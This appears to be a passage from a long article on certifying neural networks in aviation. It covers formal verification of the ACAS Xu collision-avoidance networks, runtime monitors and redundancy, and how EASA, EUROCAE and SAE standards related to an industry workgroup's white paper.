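The alternative is to train the network first and prove properties afterwards. Abstract interpretation does this by passing a whole region of inputs through the network and calculating a region that contains every output those inputs can produce. If the output region is safe, the property holds. If part of it is unsafe, the network may still be safe, because the calculated region is usually larger than the true set of outputs. Exact methods avoid this uncertainty but take much longer.

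### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Every second, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Its original design looks up the advice in tables that take up 2 GB according to the white paper and 4 GB according to Pagetti (2023). Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up about 3 MB, to reproduce the tables.

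Reluplex, an exact method, can prove properties of these networks. Each of their ReLU units outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. For a fixed set of units with positive inputs, the whole network is a linear function, and the simplex algorithm can determine whether any input in a given region violates the property. With 300 units, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, such sets. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. Its developers proved, for example, that the system gives no unnecessary turning advice under specified conditions. The method can handle only properties expressible as linear conditions on the inputs and outputs.

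The white paper describes the networks that Reluplex can handle as having 8 layers of 300 nodes each, which considerably overstates the size of the ACAS Xu networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives 6 layers of 50 neurons, or 300 neurons in total. With five inputs and five outputs, such a network has about 13,300 parameters, whereas 8 fully connected layers of 300 would have over 600,000. The smaller figure also fits the memory size, since 45 networks of 13,300 four-byte numbers occupy about 2.4 MB.

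### The workgroup's hybrid design

Several workgroup members thought that the properties proved with Reluplex were not enough for certification, partly because nobody had linked them to the collision-avoidance standard. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore used the tables themselves as the specification. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries, and required for each box $B$ that

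$$\text{advice}_{\text{network}}(B)\subseteq \text{advice}_{\text{tables}}(B).$$

Anywhere in the box, the network may give only advice that the tables allow there. The team first used DeepPoly, a fast approximate tool, which took about 15 minutes for each set of networks. The team then spent 48 to 63 hours checking the undecided boxes with the exact tools Reluplex and Planet. The boxes that still failed went into a "safety net", a small extract of the original tables. In flight, a conventional program checks which box the aircraft is in and uses the network's advice only if that box has passed.

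The earlier published networks needed a safety net of 974 kB. Damour and colleagues trained new ones that needed about 4 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is a drop from about 40,000 failed boxes to about 170, out of 304,000. They deliberately overfitted the networks and measured accuracy on the training data, which is normally bad practice but reasonable when the tables contain every case that matters. The networks were less accurate at short range, where the advice is most important. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the correct answers are "clear of conflict", so a high average score is easy to get.

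This is a convincing way to use a network without trusting it everywhere, but the demonstration was narrow. The team considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed their speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which it considered the worst case most of the time. Covering all the speeds in the tables would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as the demonstration used. At the same rate, the exact checks would take at least eight months, although computers could check many boxes in parallel. The team had not yet run the design on an aircraft computer.

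A more basic limitation is that matching the tables does not prove that aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran tested the original networks with a model of the aircraft's motion, assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying in a straight line. Working backwards from near collisions, they usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to escape. The second case suggests a limit in the design of ACAS Xu as well as in the networks, so a perfect copy of the tables might share it.

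Random simulation was a poor way to find these encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulations found only 0.07 unsafe cases on average. Bak and Tran proved safety for a version that rounds its inputs, provided the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2021), including Pagetti from the workgroup, also worked on verifying the complete control system.

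The hybrid design came with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. The case has 120 elements and covers the objectives of the aircraft-system standard ARP4754A. One claim is that the developers have identified every situation in which the networks are not robust and mitigated it. The formal checks are the evidence that these situations have been identified, and the safety net mitigates them. The team also recorded the possible objection that standardised tables might not be sufficient evidence by themselves, and answered it with simulations comparing the networks with the tables.

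In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed reusable patterns for such arguments and applied them to ACAS Xu. They based the patterns on a draft of the new aviation standard for machine learning and warned that parts might have to change to match the final text. An assurance case makes an argument easier to examine, but an authority must still decide whether to accept it.

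### Formal verification in 2025 and 2026

The white paper's survey dates from about 2020, when most proofs concerned small networks. The field has grown since, as the annual competition VNN-COMP shows. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams with 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast approximate bounds with repeated splitting of the problem.

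| Benchmark in 2026 | Size | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Properties of the collision-avoidance advice |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | That changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not alter the answer |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | That changing each input value by at most 1/255 does not alter the answer |

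The largest of these networks has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a misleading measure of progress, because proving that altering one pixel makes no difference is much easier than proving the same for the whole image. The organisers also had to make the vision transformers unusually small, and these classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. The image-classifier benchmarks mostly concern local robustness, so even a complete set of proofs would not show that a network recognises pedestrians.

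The aerospace company Collins contributed a more practical benchmark of three networks that estimate how long a mechanical component will last. The properties to verify include robustness, monotonicity and limits on the estimate for given sensor readings. Engineers can state these properties without defining what a person or a runway looks like in pixels.

Verification tools can also give wrong results. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules on rounding, because a tool may analyse a network with exact arithmetic while a computer runs it with limited precision. Close to a decision boundary, this difference can change the network's answer. A certification argument would have to show that the verified result still holds on the aircraft's computer.

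### Who needs an explanation

If developers cannot prove enough about a model, a reviewer might try to understand it instead. Decision trees are easy to understand because a person can follow each step from the first question to the result. Programmers can even use the whole tree as low-level requirements. A tree becomes harder to follow as it grows. The expert systems of the 1990s also consisted of readable rules, but users struggled to follow their reasoning because there were so many rules and it was unclear how the program selected them.

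For a neural network, the kind of explanation needed depends on who asks and why. An authority wants grounds for confidence before approval. An investigator wants to know what caused an accident, in which other situations the same fault could recur, and whether a proposed correction works. An operator has to decide what to do next. Delseny and colleagues considered three levels of autonomy:

- **Full autonomy.** No operator needs an explanation during use. The authority needs strong evidence that the system behaves safely in a very wide range of conditions, and explanations matter most to investigators after a failure.
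- **Autonomy with handover.** The operator has to understand the situation, why the system is handing over control and which actions are available. Details of the network's reasoning could waste time that the operator needs to react.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The operator checks the system's decisions and can overrule them. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has time to examine the reasons for it. A driver needs to see at once which object the car is reacting to.

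The workgroup included explainability among the eight properties it considered collectively necessary, but asked how far certification needs it. It accepted that a model could remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification required otherwise. It noted that no reliable method existed for showing that an explanation of a network is correct. A plausible but false explanation could give an authority unjustified confidence. If researchers could extract a complete causal account of what a network does, engineers could use that account instead of the network.

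These are good reasons not to demand explanations for their own sake, but an investigator may still have to establish why a network failed, even if it was approved entirely on the basis of tests and proofs.

### Monitors and backup systems

When neither proofs nor explanations are enough, the rest of the system has to contain the model's failures. A monitor can check the inputs, the outputs or the network's internal activity. In the Simplex architecture, it switches control from a high-performing but less trusted component to a simpler one that engineers can verify. The ACAS Xu safety net works similarly, but its developers identified the unsafe regions in advance. More recently, in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues applied Simplex to autonomous systems that use deep learning.

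For a camera, the monitor has to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. One method surveyed in the white paper measures how far the network's internal response to an image is from its typical responses to each class. Another records the patterns of active units that occur during training and raises an alarm when a new one appears. A third estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution, but some models that do this gave high probabilities to out-of-distribution images. The workgroup considered detecting such images an open problem and did not regard these monitors as reliable.

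Monitors would have to meet a demanding standard. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one normal image in 1,000 would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Requiring several suspicious images in a row would reduce the number of alarms but delay the response to a real problem. Tests with known unusual images cannot show how well the monitor will detect unusual images that nobody thought of.

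Redundancy is the other traditional safeguard. With two components, a system can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state. With three, it can follow the majority and keep operating. The benefit depends on whether the components fail independently:

$$\Pr(A\text{ and }B\text{ fail})=\Pr(A\text{ fails})\times\Pr(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

If two networks, $A$ and $B$, each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. If instead $B$ fails on a tenth of the inputs on which $A$ fails, both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. With three networks, two that make the same mistake can outvote the correct one.

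Two trained models can fail together for many reasons. Their training data may lack the same rare situation or contain the same labelling errors, or fog may hide an object from both. Delseny and colleagues suggested varying the data, the type of model, the software framework, the sensors and the hardware. Each kind of variation protects against different faults. Separate computers, for example, help with a hardware failure but not with a gap in the training data. The Munich team's two sign-reading networks differed in design and training images, but both depended on the same camera. The workgroup did not settle how to measure whether two models are different enough.

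A conventional backup would be more clearly independent, but developers often choose machine learning because no conventional program performs the task as well. ACAS Xu is unusual in having tables to fall back on. A vision system may have no equivalent backup, so its designers need a safe action that does not depend on recognising the scene, such as stopping a train or abandoning a landing.

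## How regulators, standards bodies and industry received it

Several people worked on both the white paper and the aviation rules that followed it, and a few later publications cite it. Many more resemble it without citing it, but that is weak evidence of influence because other groups were already working on the same problem. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, had set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. EASA had published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, four months before the workgroup finished the first version of the white paper.

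No aviation authority appears to have published an assessment of the white paper as a whole. EASA has the closest documented connection to it.

### EASA's reviewer and the Daedalean reports

Delseny and colleagues thanked Guillaume Soudain of EASA as one of 16 reviewers of the second version. At least 12 of the others worked for organisations that had also supplied authors. The white paper states that its content does not commit the reviewers or their employers, so Soudain's help was not an endorsement by EASA. Four years later, the agenda for an EASA conference (EASA, 2025) listed him as the agency's programme manager for AI. It is therefore plausible that the white paper influenced EASA's thinking, but this connection does not show that any particular rule came from the paper.

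Soudain also co-wrote *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) with Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues. It presents the results of a project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software using machine learning. The project ended in May 2021, and the 2024 version adds an appendix on graphics processors. The report discusses the white paper in one sentence, which describes it as covering similar topics "with compatible findings". It also lists the white paper among the publications that cite the first EASA–Daedalean report, from March 2020, so the documented borrowing in this case is by the workgroup from EASA.

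The 2020 report introduced a process for "learning assurance", EASA's term for confidence in how developers trained and checked a model. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding these steps in the middle:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and prepare datasets that meet them.
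2. They choose the types of model to try, the measures of success and the training environment, then train until they have a best model.
3. They evaluate that model on test data to find out how well it generalises and where it fails.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that its performance has survived the conversion.
5. They check independently that the data match the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.

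The fourth step of EASA's framework covers implementation much more extensively than the white paper did. Otherwise, the framework has a counterpart for each of the workgroup's seven challenges. EASA (2026) summarised the framework for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

| Challenge in the white paper | Corresponding evidence or controls in EASA's framework |
|---|---|
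| Probabilistic assessment | Performance in the declared operational domain, with a link to the safety assessment |
| Resilience | Monitoring in service, with alerts, override and recovery for the people involved |
| Specifiability | Requirements, the intended function and the limits of use |
| Data quality | Controls on collection, selection, labelling and representativeness |
| Explainability | Information that suits the needs of users, organisations and authorities |
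| Robustness | Robustness testing, with evidence for abnormal and edge cases |
| Verifiability | Verification and validation |

EASA's topics overlap closely with the white paper's seven challenges, though EASA also covers human factors, ethics and cybersecurity, which are not among them. The overlap may not mean that the paper influenced EASA, because anyone who compared machine learning with the existing standards would probably arrive at a similar list. The same caution applies to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine-learning applications, which according to EASA studied generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

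### Where the two approaches differ

The problems that the two groups identified can fairly be called "compatible", but the groups differed about some of the remedies. Cima and colleagues expected statistical guarantees to provide probabilities for a model's different kinds of failure. The workgroup had called one such guarantee practically intractable for deep networks.

They also differed about how to check that images are representative. Cima and colleagues recommended something close to dividing images by known factors, which the workgroup had thought futile for most open scenes. Engineers would list operating parameters such as altitude and object size, add measurable image properties such as brightness and contrast, and compare the distribution of each with the expected one. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many to compare directly, so the method replaces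 each image with a short list of numbers.

In mathematical terms, if $\pi$ is the function that reduces an image to that list, then

$$D \text{ is a fair sample of } X \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(D) \text{ is a fair sample of } \pi(X),$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $X$ is everything the system could encounter. The reverse does not hold in general. A dataset with too few dark images fails the check, but one with the right share of dark images may still lack something that nobody thought to measure. The method can therefore expose a bad dataset without proving that another is good, which leaves much of the workgroup's objection standing.

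On explainability, both groups warned that a plausible explanation could create false confidence. Cima and colleagues nevertheless found a use for explanation methods. Engineers can use them to look for faults in the training data without having to trust a full account of the network's reasoning. For example, a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a part with a similar triangular shape. Explanation methods can reveal when a network relies on this kind of shortcut.

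The EASA–Daedalean team was also wary of relying on a monitor and a simple backup. It cited an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far off course, or if the network's output differs greatly from that of a conventional vision program. Stopping is simple, but a stationary aircraft on a runway may be in more danger than a moving one. In other applications, a monitor that can recognise danger may have to be as complex as the network it supervises. At the time, EASA did not accept the ASTM standard for this kind of architecture as a means of compliance (a recognised way to show that a product meets the rules).

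### The workgroup's members in WG-114/G-34

The white paper's authors had a more direct route into aviation standards through WG-114/G-34, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE. Some of them were already members when the white paper appeared. Christophe Gabreau of Airbus and Baptiste Lefevre of Thales, who both co-wrote the white paper, wrote about the committee's field in *AI for Future Skies*, with Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Fateh Kaakai of Thales and Sandrine Serres of Airbus as the committee's chairs. Neither chair co-wrote the white paper, although their companies employed several people who did.

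The committee also reviewed the existing standards, and SAE issued the review as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) on 30 April, about a month after the white paper appeared. The committee later summarised its concerns, saying that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model or trace it to the functions it has to perform. The workgroup had similar concerns, but the committee probably did not take its own from the published white paper, because EUROCAE's *WG-114* page dates its edition of the review to 31 December 2020. The similarity more likely arose because the two groups shared members and were examining the same standards.

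*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (2022), by Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, provides firmer evidence that the committee's members used the white paper. It describes the process at the core of the committee's new standard and compares the standard's draft objectives with seven other publications, including the white paper and EASA's concept paper. Only three of the seven covered more than half of the objectives. This measure suits standards better than a list of open questions like the white paper, so it is not a good test of the white paper's quality. But the comparison shows that people writing the standard, including Dmitriev of the Munich team, had examined the white paper in detail.

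### What the new standard covers

The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. An earlier EUROCAE page listed the end of 2025, and the committee later aimed for June 2026 and then the third quarter of that year. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments.

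SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like the white paper, its first issue covers only offline supervised learning. The committee plans to add other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

A larger restriction is that developers may not use the standard above Level C or the equivalent levels for air traffic equipment. The workgroup had considered systems at every level, including the most critical. The committee presented the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. On many light aircraft, according to EUROCAE, a function may need only Level C even if its failure would be catastrophic. The first issue of the standard could therefore cover more severe failures on a light aircraft than on an airliner.

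The draft addresses several of the seven challenges through the development process. System-level requirements govern the model's performance, the quality of the data and the development process, which covers much of the specifiability and data quality challenges. The committee also assigned implementation and verification to a dedicated subgroup. As in DO-178C, the objectives depend on how severe a failure would be.

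The draft's process does not cover hazard assessment or the design of the surrounding system. Applicants still have to do both under existing standards, and most of the work on resilience falls under those standards too. The link between a model's error rate and a permitted failure rate also depends on the hazard assessment. The first issue excludes human factors, so it does not settle what a pilot or controller needs to know about a model's output. A new subgroup is working on that question.

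The workgroup had compared a model's mistakes to random hardware failures. The committee instead treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or not, but it also ties safety to meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These positions are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold, since no useful vision model is right about every image. On that reading, the committee rejected the comparison with hardware but kept the workgroup's practical conclusion that someone has to specify how many mistakes are acceptable.

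### European and American rules

A standard becomes much more useful to a developer when an authority accepts it as a means of compliance. EUROCAE wants that status for ED-324, and EASA referred to the draft in its first proposed rules on AI.

EASA published those rules as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the purpose is to make AI trustworthy in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people (which EASA calls Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human user's role, so a Level 1 system does not necessarily have a low assurance level. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety.

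A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

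EASA's technical guidance has moved well beyond the white paper's subject. On 3 June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The workgroup had left out reinforcement learning because supervised learning seemed a more reasonable first step towards certification. The draft also covers Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

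In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, relying on industry standards where possible, and treating models fixed before service separately from those that keep learning. This is consistent with ED-324's narrow scope, but the committee's presentation to the FAA does not commit the agency to accept the standard. Warwick noted in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that Europe and the United States struggle to harmonise their aviation rules because they make them so differently.

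The two authorities have cooperated on an "Abstraction Layer", a set of criteria that any alternative method of development assurance must meet. A EUROCAE group is using it to write a software standard for lower-risk aviation and intends to cover AI. Like the property-based certification that the workgroup discussed, the Abstraction Layer lets developers propose a different method if they can justify it against agreed criteria.

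### Research and industry

Two literature surveys from 2021 cover much of the same ground as the white paper, but neither came from a fully independent group. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, by Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, concentrates on robustness and explainability. Gabreau co-wrote the white paper, and Vidot had occasionally taken part in the workgroup. *How to certify machine learning based safety-critical systems?*, by Tambon and colleagues, who worked on the Canadian side of DEEL, reviews 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, including research on safe reinforcement learning.

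Companies from the workgroup have continued to develop similar methods. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) covers everything from system engineering, including safety and the operational domain, to algorithm design and implementation. Airbus and Thales also contribute through the standards committee. Railway signalling, SNCF's field, provided test cases for some of the later research on datasets and conformal prediction. This is good evidence that the companies still consider the subject important, but it does not show that any of them has used the white paper to certify a product.

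Many current proposals would keep a person in charge. Ryan reported that EASA had chosen 10 finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its September conference. One finalist helps flight crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot, and another helps engineers with certification paperwork. EASA proposes that a tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its task, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that reflects the risk.
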